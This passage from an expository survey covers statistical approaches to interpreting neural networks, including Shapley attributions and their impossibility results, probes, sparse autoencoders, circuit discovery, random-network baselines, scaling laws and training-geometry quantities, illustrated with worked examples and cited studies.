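The axioms determine how to divide v, but not how to define it. A network needs a value for every input, so someone has to decide what to feed in for the unknown ones. They can be drawn independently of the known inputs, as in partial dependence, or conditionally, from cases that share the known values. For the example function at (1,1) in the correlated population, v is

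| Known inputs | Others drawn independently | Others drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| x₁ = 1 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Both | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With independent draws, x₁ adds 1.4 when it comes first (from 3.1 to 4.5) and 3 when it comes second (from 4 to 7). Its share is the average, 2.2, which leaves 1.7 for x₂. With conditional draws, x₁ adds 2.9 or 1.2, depending on the order, so its share is 2.05 and x₂ gets 1.85. Both pairs of shares add up to 3.9.

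The independent version measures how much the output changes when the model is given this value instead of a random one, while the conditional version measures how much learning this value changes the best guess at the prediction. The shares are more equal in the conditional version because each input gives information about the other. As with body mass index in the mortality model, conditional draws can give a share to an input that the model ignores. For the model 7x₁ at (1,1) in the same population, x₂ gets 1.05 of the 3.5 by which the prediction exceeds the average.

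For a linear model with independent draws, an input's share is its coefficient times its distance from its average. A Portuguese grade of 15 is 2.45 above the average, so it adds 0.77 × 2.45 = 1.9 points to a pupil's predicted maths grade, and dividing that share by 2.45 recovers the coefficient. For the example function, the same division does not recover the effect of x₁. At (1,1), x₁ is 0.5 above its average, so dividing its share of 2.2 by 0.5 gives 4.4, but switching x₁ off lowers the output by 6.

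An exact calculation needs v for every group of inputs, and twenty inputs form more than a million groups. The software therefore samples groups, and for images it blocks out whole patches of pixels.

Integrated gradients, a popular alternative for networks, calculates each input's share of the change in output by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual one. These shares also add up to the difference between the two outputs. From (0,0) to (1,1), they are 4 for x₁ and 3 for x₂ in network A. In network B, they are 2 and 5, because the path runs along the kink of the hidden unit, where the usual software takes the slope to be zero. The networks agree on every real case, but integrated gradients also uses the outputs for values between 0 and 1, which yes/no inputs never take.

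### Why an attribution is not a slope

People often interpret attributions as if they were coefficients. They assume that raising an input with a positive attribution would raise the output, and that an input with an attribution of zero has no effect. For example, researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain patient entry criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

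Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such conclusions can be no more reliable than guesses. Their theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline population, similar to Shapley's efficiency axiom. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

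A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.3, when the average score is 0.5. Completeness fixes the attribution to income at −0.2 whether a small raise would increase or reduce the applicant's score, because the local slope does not enter the calculation.

The proof generalises this example. For any two ways the output might respond to an input near a given case, such as rising and falling, one can build a model with each response. One can then change both models' outputs farther from that case, where the baseline population still has some cases, until the averages produce the same attribution. Linearity extends the construction to models with many inputs.

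The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that part of the baseline population lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include bent ones, as it is for moderately sized ReLU networks. The pupil's attribution could be converted back into a slope because linear models cannot bend.

Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the attribution can reliably distinguish the two responses. For instance, a rule guaranteed to recognise falling models at least 80% of the time can't be guaranteed to recognise rising ones more than 20% of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and guessed "falling" 80% of the time would do equally well.

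This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a small linear model to the predictions around a case, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was near chance.

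The theorem does not rule out other ways of answering these questions. For a small enough change, the gradient is reliable by definition. For larger changes, an analyst can alter the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark. The test would never give a false positive and would detect a real response more than 90% of the time, provided the network's output cannot change too abruptly.

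### Rankings that change

Attributions also differ from one another. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) measured these differences on tabular data in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* They split each data set at random 100 times, refitted the models and compared the resulting input rankings. Their fourteen methods included the coefficients of linear models, permutation importance, Shapley values and several gradient methods. They summed attributions over all training cases to get one ranking per model.

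The rankings were often unstable and much less stable than the predictions. On a DNA-sequencing data set, permutation importance with a random forest scored over 0.9 for stability, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was always the most stable. Different methods also gave different rankings for the same data, although related methods, such as those based on trees, agreed more closely.

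Gan and colleagues found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its rankings. Their main evidence is that few of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, so a weak association could still exist. Still, their results show that high accuracy does not guarantee a stable ranking.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) points out that stability is not sufficient either. A method that always listed the inputs in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable. An unstable ranking can also be correct each time, because equally good models can rely on different inputs. For example, if every case is (0,0) or (1,1), the models 7x₁ and 7x₂ make the same predictions from different inputs.

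*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this into a theorem with a computer-checked proof. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The proof takes only a few lines. If one good model relies more on x₁ and another relies more on x₂, a faithful ranking has to change between them, so it cannot be stable. Leaving x₁ and x₂ tied avoids the contradiction, but then the ranking doesn't show which of them a particular model relies on more.

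### Importance for what?

Bordt and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. Attribution methods are meant to show which inputs are important to a prediction. Unlike the definitions of computability, which converged, they give very different answers, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea.

Shapley's axioms don't provide the other kind of argument, in which a list of reasonable properties leaves only one formula. They are consistent with both 2.2 and 2.05 for x₁ in the example, because they don't specify how to treat the unknown inputs. They also don't connect an input's share to what would happen if that input changed.

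The diagnosis is slightly too sweeping, since each version of the Shapley value answers an exact question, but few people have that question. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would get it approved, not how the gap between their score and the average divides up over every order of the inputs. Bordt and colleagues give counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision, as an example of a method with a clear interpretation. If the example function scored loan applications and approval required at least 5, an applicant at (1,0) would score 2 and could be told that x₂ has to change. This explanation is easy to understand and clearly applies only to applicants in that position.

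They also doubt that benchmarks can settle which attribution method is best. People choose between the mean and the median based on what each measures, not on how they perform on a set of representative distributions.

Statisticians have responded by asking narrower questions that data can answer. In *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Allen (2025) estimates how much worse a model's predictions would be without a given input, with a confidence interval for the estimate. The method fits thousands of small models, each to a random selection of cases and inputs. For each case, it averages the predictions of the models fitted without that case, then compares this with the average for the subset of those models that also lacked the input. Allen applied the method to small neural networks that predicted the ratings of 15,975 cocktails from their ingredients.

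A related measure is meant to detect interactions. It adds the increases in error from removing each of two inputs alone, then subtracts the increase from removing both. For the example function in the balanced population, with the best possible model each time, this gives 5 + 3.25 − 7.25 = 1, which is the variance of the interaction. In the correlated population, it gives 3.2 + 2.08 − 10.49 = −5.21. Allen interprets a negative value as a sign that two important inputs are correlated but do not interact. These inputs do interact, but their correlation hides it, so even a precisely defined measure must be interpreted carefully when inputs are correlated.

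### Judging an attribution by a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers first state a decision that an explanation is supposed to improve. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5, so the best policy is to order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

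Using hospital records and chest X-rays, researchers estimated that an ideal decision-maker with all the patient data would score about 0.12 higher than one who treated every patient alike, an improvement of roughly a quarter. No explanation could raise a doctor's score above that of the ideal decision-maker. SHAP values, for example, are calculated from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so they would give an ideal decision-maker with the same data no new information.

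An explanation can still help real doctors, who do not extract all the information in an X-ray. Guo and colleagues compared how much four kinds of explanation reveal about the disease on their own. SHAP and LIME revealed less than examples of similar patients, and all four fell far short of the ceiling. Their usefulness in practice may follow a different order, which only an experiment with doctors could show. Experiments on AI-assisted decisions have been discouraging so far. Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

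Scoring explanations this way assumes that the decision problem, as stated, includes everything that matters. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a discussion of the work on a statistics blog, a reader imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made their job less secure. The officer might approve the loan on principle, even if doing so lowered the officer's score. Hullman agreed that explanations can be valuable when the decision problem is set up wrongly.

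That use still requires the explanation to describe the model accurately. A small SHAP value for gender would not show that gender had little effect on the applicant's score. The loan officer could test the effect more directly by changing the gender entry and running the model again, although the model might also infer gender from other entries.

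## Summaries of what happens inside a network

Attributions suit a loan model because its inputs are quantities people already understand, such as income. The inputs to most modern networks are pixels or tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's text. An attribution to a single pixel explains little, because the same pixel can show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next, and what a network recognises depends on thousands of pixels together. Researchers therefore looked for better units among the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it processes an input.

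They also wanted to know how a network reaches its answers, and its inputs and outputs alone may not show this. Networks A and B from the first section, for example, return the same outputs but have different hidden units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the turn to activations with the rise of brain imaging, which psychologists took up partly because too many theories fitted people's behaviour equally well.

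### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually a linear or logistic regression, that predicts a property of the input from the activations at one layer. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's fifth layer registers if a film review is favourable. They run labelled reviews through the model, record the layer's activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and fit

log odds that the review is favourable = a + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

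The summary quantity is the probe's accuracy on reviews that weren't used to fit it, or its R-squared if the property is a number. It measures how well a simple formula can recover the property from that layer.

The hidden unit in network A switches on exactly when both inputs are present, so a probe on that unit can tell whether both are present with perfect accuracy. Network B computes the example function perfectly, but its hidden unit is 0 for (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). In the correlated population, a probe on that unit can therefore do no better than always answer "no", which is right in 60% of cases.

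A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the information affects the output. Activations can contain information from the input that the network never uses.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only properties that somebody thought to label. Inspecting the activations one at a time is not a good alternative, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, as Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, note in their review of the field. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time:

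z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and ĥ is the reconstruction. The list z is much longer than h, but nearly all of its entries are zero. Each column of W₂ is a dictionary entry, which researchers call a feature, and z gives each feature's strength for the current input. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ. To keep z sparse, some versions add a penalty and others allow only a fixed number of nonzero entries.

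*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Its autoencoders describe the 768 activations at each token with at most 64 of 16,384 features. To learn what a feature means, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is strongest and writes a description.

The result is a dictionary of the recurring features that make up the layer's activations, and a short list of the features active for each input. The training doesn't ensure that the network uses these features in its own calculations, or that people have words for them.

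### Circuits

Features describe the activations at one place, but many behaviours arise from components working together across layers (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks that process the information at each position. Every component reads a running total and adds its output to it.

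Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the basic technique for finding circuits, activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the network on a normal prompt and record all the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the behaviour.
3. Repeat one of the runs, but give one component the activation it had in the other run. Measure how much the output changes.

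A component is necessary for a behaviour if inserting its corrupted activation into the normal run disrupts that behaviour, and sufficient to restore it if inserting its normal activation into the corrupted run brings the behaviour back.

The two small networks show how this works. The normal input is (1,1), with output 7, and corruption means switching off one of the inputs. Patching the hidden unit's corrupted value into the normal run gives these results:

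| Corruption | Total fall in output | Fall from patching the hidden unit in A | Fall from patching the hidden unit in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ switched off | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ switched off | 5 | 4 | 0 |

When x₂ is switched off, the hidden unit in B stays at 0, and the direct link carries the whole effect. Patching can therefore distinguish the networks, which no input-output summary could do, but only with the right corruption.

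Automated methods score every connection in this way, or estimate the scores from gradients to save time, and keep the ones that matter most. The researcher supplies the prompts, the type of corruption and a cut-off; the methods don't fit an equation to data. A diagram of the remaining connections then shows which parts are enough to produce the behaviour.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested circuits in GPT-2 Small for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Asiaee measured how strongly the model preferred the right name. Copying the activations of just 13 of the model's 144 attention heads from normal runs into corrupted ones restored an average of 97.2% of the lost preference.

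That is a high score for 9% of the heads, but a circuit of only three "name mover" heads restored 96.4%. These heads write the name into the output, so copying their activations also copies the answer, regardless of how the rest of the model computed it. A high recovery score shows that the answer passes through the circuit, but the circuit may leave out most of the computation that produced it.

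### Findings in random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested so many places that some would match by chance, and it had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model from Google. The experiment replaced the model's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations still correlated "significantly" with whether the sentence was favourable. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than guessing.

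Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the weak correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is a harder case because it really can predict sentiment. A random network still turns each word into its own list of numbers, so a probe can learn which lists go with "terrible" and which with "wonderful". The probe is therefore using information that was already in the sentences and that the network only preserved.

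The paper's remedy is to replace "better than guessing" with "better than a random network". Researchers apply the same method to many copies of the network with randomised weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

Twenty copies are enough for p to fall below 0.05, provided that the real network beats them all.

For the main sentiment test, the paper used 1,000 sentences and a separate probe for each layer of the trained BERT. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Accuracy well above chance, the usual evidence, therefore had not established that BERT represents sentiment. It may still do so, since its advantage over the copies grew steadily towards the later layers, and a larger test might confirm it.

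Other findings partly held up. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, remained significant in BERT's middle layers, though the effects were much smaller than they appear when compared with guessing. Another test used Pythia-160M, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, already gave an R-squared of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did clearly better by that point, so training had contributed something, but most of the apparent geographic information was already in the initial representations.

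Sparse autoencoders need the same control. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others, who trained autoencoders on random transformers and still got features with plausible automatic descriptions. A convincing description, like a convincing saliency map, is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

A finding can pass the random-network test and still be only one of many that fit, which means that it is not identifiable. The formal definition of that term starts from a statistical model, a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each possible setting θ of its parameters. The model is identifiable if

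θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

In words, different settings always predict different observations, so enough data would reveal the right one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea of identifiability to explanations of networks. Researchers first choose which explanations to consider, which questions about the network an explanation must answer, and how to measure its errors. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest average error, not counting differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

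The paper's smallest example of failure has one yes/no input, X, and two internal units, A and B, which both copy X. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. The first two columns of results below come from this test. For the last two, the researcher also forces one unit to 1 while X is 0. If a circuit that leaves out a unit is correct, forcing that unit to 1 should not change the output.

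| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the usual test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small and play identical roles in the network. Only the extra interventions rule out every circuit except the one with both units. It was obvious which interventions to add here, but finding them is an open problem in a large network, where one component may take over from another only in some contexts.

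Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three units and computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check for x₁ without x₂, check for x₂ without x₁, and accept either. These procedures differ, so an explanation should specify which one the network uses.

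The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, Méloux and colleagues listed the ways to interpret its units as logical steps, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit. They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network where interventions had the effects each procedure predicted. Both procedures fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

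The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Some of these interpretations probably differ only in minor details, so the totals exaggerate the disagreement. But the conflict between the two procedures is real, and perfect scores on the standard tests did not resolve it.

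Circuits that look different can still share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

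To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. They conclude that the search procedure picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. This is more reassuring than the count of logical interpretations, since the part that matters may be stable even if the diagram changes. The evidence comes mainly from a very simple task, with a smaller replication on matching verbs to their subjects, and the tests could not detect specialisation inside a component.

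They also found that a common way of scoring circuits greatly overstates their accuracy. If a circuit includes one connection from a component, many studies leave all of that component's outgoing connections working. Keeping only the connections in the circuit lowered its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### How much the results vary

Since the 1920s, researchers who report a regression coefficient have been able to estimate how much it could have varied by chance. Papers on circuits rarely include such an estimate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation for circuits in three small language models on three standard tasks.

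The effect of patching a single connection in GPT-2 Small varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half its mean. A connection therefore has no fixed importance, much as x₁ in the example function adds 2 in some cases and 6 in others. When a popular gradient-based estimate replaced exact patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would have about 14 in common. Fresh prompts of the same kind gave 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Resampling probably gives a lower score because it repeats some prompts and omits more than a third, so the search has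 less information. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores at least 0.8 under resampling.

The researcher's settings mattered even more. In one task, a model must complete a range of years with a later year than the one given. Two versions of the same method found circuits for this task in one of Meta's Llama models. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so a researcher could not choose between them on accuracy.

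On the task with Mary and John, two other procedures found circuits that had only one connection in common, but both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of the prompts, so the difference between them may just mean that the search had failed. Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish instability caused by too little data or a crude approximation, which can be reduced, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. High variance is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

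The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights. Two autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

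Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and got a more favourable figure. On average, a feature from one run had a match in 75% of the others. They counted two features as a match if the angle between them was less than about 45 degrees, which is far closer than chance would produce but still allows the features to differ. The two results come from different models, dictionary sizes and matching procedures, so neither is a general rate.

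The average also doesn't show that most features fell into two groups. Many reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller number reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable features caused clear damage.

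As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of the space of activations in every run, so they were not pure noise. In roughly the same way, two people can describe every location on a map, one using distances north and east and the other using distances north-east and north-west. If a region of activations has no preferred directions, the ones an autoencoder learns depend on its random start. Researchers can therefore put more trust in the region than in any one of those features. They can also train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries this way, the reconstructions were nearly as accurate as before.

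### Margins of error for interventions

Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, tries to give experiments on activations the margins of error that coefficients have. It begins by requiring researchers to state exactly what they are estimating:

θ = average score over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions

The score must lie between 0 and 1. For the circuits in GPT-2 Small, it is the proportion of the lost preference that patching restores. Researchers sample inputs and interventions, calculate the scores, and report a confidence interval for θ.

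An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance. Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which makes false findings more likely. Asiaee uses intervals that allow for this. An imaginary gambler bets against each candidate value of θ, and the method rules out a candidate once the gambler has turned one dollar into twenty. If the candidate is correct and the bets are fair, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however often researchers check. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures, as long as they reweight the scores to match the original population.

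After 2,000 pairs of prompts, measured recovery for the 13-head circuit was 0.972, with an interval of about 0.005 on either side. Establishing that recovery was above 0.95 took 357 pairs. A simpler method, which doesn't account for how little the scores vary, could not establish this with 2,000. So sampling error is manageable for this kind of measurement, at least in a small model on a well-studied task.

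Asiaee's other main test compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee replaced some activations with those from another image and checked whether both versions gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both numbers describe the same simplification, so a fidelity score has to be reported with the population of interventions it was measured on, just as a share of variance has to be reported with its population of cases.

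Asiaee acknowledges that the intervals do not show whether the explanation is the right one. In the network where A and B both copy X, the circuit with A alone and the circuit with B alone would each get a perfect score on the usual test, with a very narrow interval.

In a May 2026 review, Maleki and colleagues, a group of twelve statisticians, observe that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete. They suggest that statisticians could define the "variance explained" by a circuit, by analogy with R-squared. They list this as a future direction and give no formula or experiment.

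One natural way to measure how much a circuit explains is to take the average squared gap between the circuit's output and the network's, divide it by the variance of the network's output, and subtract the result from 1. A definition would also have to specify what happens to the parts outside the circuit. Suppose the proposed circuit in network A is its two direct links, without the hidden unit. In the correlated population, this circuit explains 39% of the variance if the hidden unit is set to 0, but 63% if the unit is held at its average value. Correlated inputs would also cause the same problem for this measure as they do for variance shares. If two units both copy X, each would explain 100% on its own.

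## Summaries of training and of the whole network

Unlike circuits and dictionaries of features, which describe parts of a network, some quantities summarize the whole network or its training in a few numbers. Researchers use the most common one to predict, before training a language model, how well it will perform.

### Scaling laws

Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token in a large body of text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −log p over many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to their losses:

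L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited training, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set how large these losses are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The five constants are like regression coefficients, fitted to data in which each case is an entire trained network.

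*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives the constants more precisely than the original paper, having found them in comments in its source files:

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Here are its predictions for two models from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla, whose training took roughly the same amount of computation:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Predicted loss |
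|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training. A loss of 1.97 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 14.0%, and a loss of 1.92 means 14.6%. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks despite this seemingly tiny difference.

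The law changed how companies spent their money. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already fitted power laws to the loss, and it recommended using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and token count should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

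These laws predict loss far beyond the runs used to fit them. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to networks for particle physics, then trained five more networks with up to 113 times the computation of the largest run in the fit. The law predicted their loss to within 0.66%. But accuracy depends on the form of the equation. In *Skaling* (2026), the form used by Hoffmann and colleagues was off by about 2.3% on average when predicting the loss of 112 high-compute runs, while a new form was off by 0.60%. An error of 2.3% is as large as the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

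The original margin of error was also wrong. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data points from the published graphs and recalculated the interval for the exponent that links the best model size to computation. The new interval was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, that much uncertainty changes the recommended size by a factor of about 1.4, but the advice to scale size and data equally still holds. A common shortcut, starting each resampled fit from the original solution instead of from scratch, reproduces the narrow interval.

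People who use language models care about what the models can do, and loss is only a proxy for that. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted benchmark accuracy directly and predicted it for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below three percentage points. The fit left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, so it is little help for predicting accuracy on a task that small models cannot do at all.

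### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Unlike scaling laws, which concern the end of training, sharpness describes a point during training. We can picture the loss as a landscape whose height depends on the parameters. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where this landscape curves most, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the parameters downhill by the slope times a step size η. Take a single parameter θ and a bowl-shaped loss ½sθ², which has sharpness s. Its slope is sθ, so one step gives

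new θ = θ − ηsθ = (1 − ηs)θ

With a step size η of 0.01 and a sharpness s of 150, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so θ overshoots the minimum but gets closer to it each time. With a sharpness of 250, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so θ gets farther away. The boundary between the two cases is s = 2/η, which here is 200.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness rises during training until it reaches this boundary, about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall. This is surprising because one would expect training to stay well below the boundary or to fail. If the researcher cuts the step size, sharpness immediately starts rising again and stops at the new, higher boundary. Theorists have since worked out that, because real loss landscapes are not perfect bowls, the growing oscillations push the parameters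 towards flatter regions, which shrinks the oscillations.

So the sharpness of a network trained in this way may reflect little except the chosen step size. The clean result applies to training that uses all the data at every step, whereas large models use a small batch at a time.

Sharpness has another weakness as a summary, because it depends on which weights the network uses to compute a function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output equals the input. With an input of 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and the sharpness at any solution is a² + b². This is 2 when a = b = 1 but about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both networks compute the same function.

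### The local learning coefficient

This little network has two parameters, but only their product matters, so in effect it has one. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a quantity that is meant to measure this effective complexity. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a plain definition. Start from a trained network at a low point of the loss, and let V(c) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most c higher. As c shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as

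V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

If two parameters both matter and the loss is a round bowl, the acceptable settings form a disc with area proportional to c, so λ is 1. For the network with loss ½(ab − 1)², they form a thin strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √c, so λ is ½, both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1. In ordinary cases λ is half the number of parameters that matter. It can be lower, such as ¼ for a single parameter with loss θ⁴, because that loss is unusually flat near its minimum.

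The coefficient therefore accounts for the duplicate settings that make individual weights so hard to interpret. It is difficult to compute for a real network, where researchers have to estimate the volume by moving the parameters at random near the solution, often for many passes through the data. It also measures how complex a network is without identifying what makes it complex, so two networks with the same λ could have learned entirely different things.

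### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that results like these are the beginnings of a theory, which they call learning mechanics. They see the obstacle to such a theory as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Researchers know the equations that govern training and can record every weight at every step, a level of access that most sciences lack, but the number of interacting parts makes a theory hard to develop.

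Physicists describe a gas by relating its pressure, volume and temperature, without tracking individual molecules. Simon and colleagues expect the same approach to work for networks, and cite scaling laws and the edge of stability as examples. They also point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, including some without non-linear functions, which learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Another example is very wide networks, where a theorist can describe the whole population of units without following each one. Research on wide networks has produced scaling rules that let engineers find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a much larger one.

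Networks with different designs also tend to learn similar internal representations, which suggests a common explanation. But how similar the representations look depends on the measure used.

Simon and colleagues' case is good for the quantities they discuss, but they chose those quantities for their regular behavior. They acknowledge that no one has found a simple law for most large-scale statistics of a network. Researchers also cannot reliably predict the exponents in a scaling law from current theory. They have to measure them, much as Kepler worked out his laws of planetary motion from observations before Newton explained them.

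Lillicrap and Kording had questioned the comparison with gases in 2019, in writing about brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while a brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since the animal's birth. A trained unit in a network is also more like the cell than the atom. Laws about loss are still possible, because loss is an average over a vast number of tokens and individual peculiarities cancel out. But those peculiarities may determine the network's answer to a single question.

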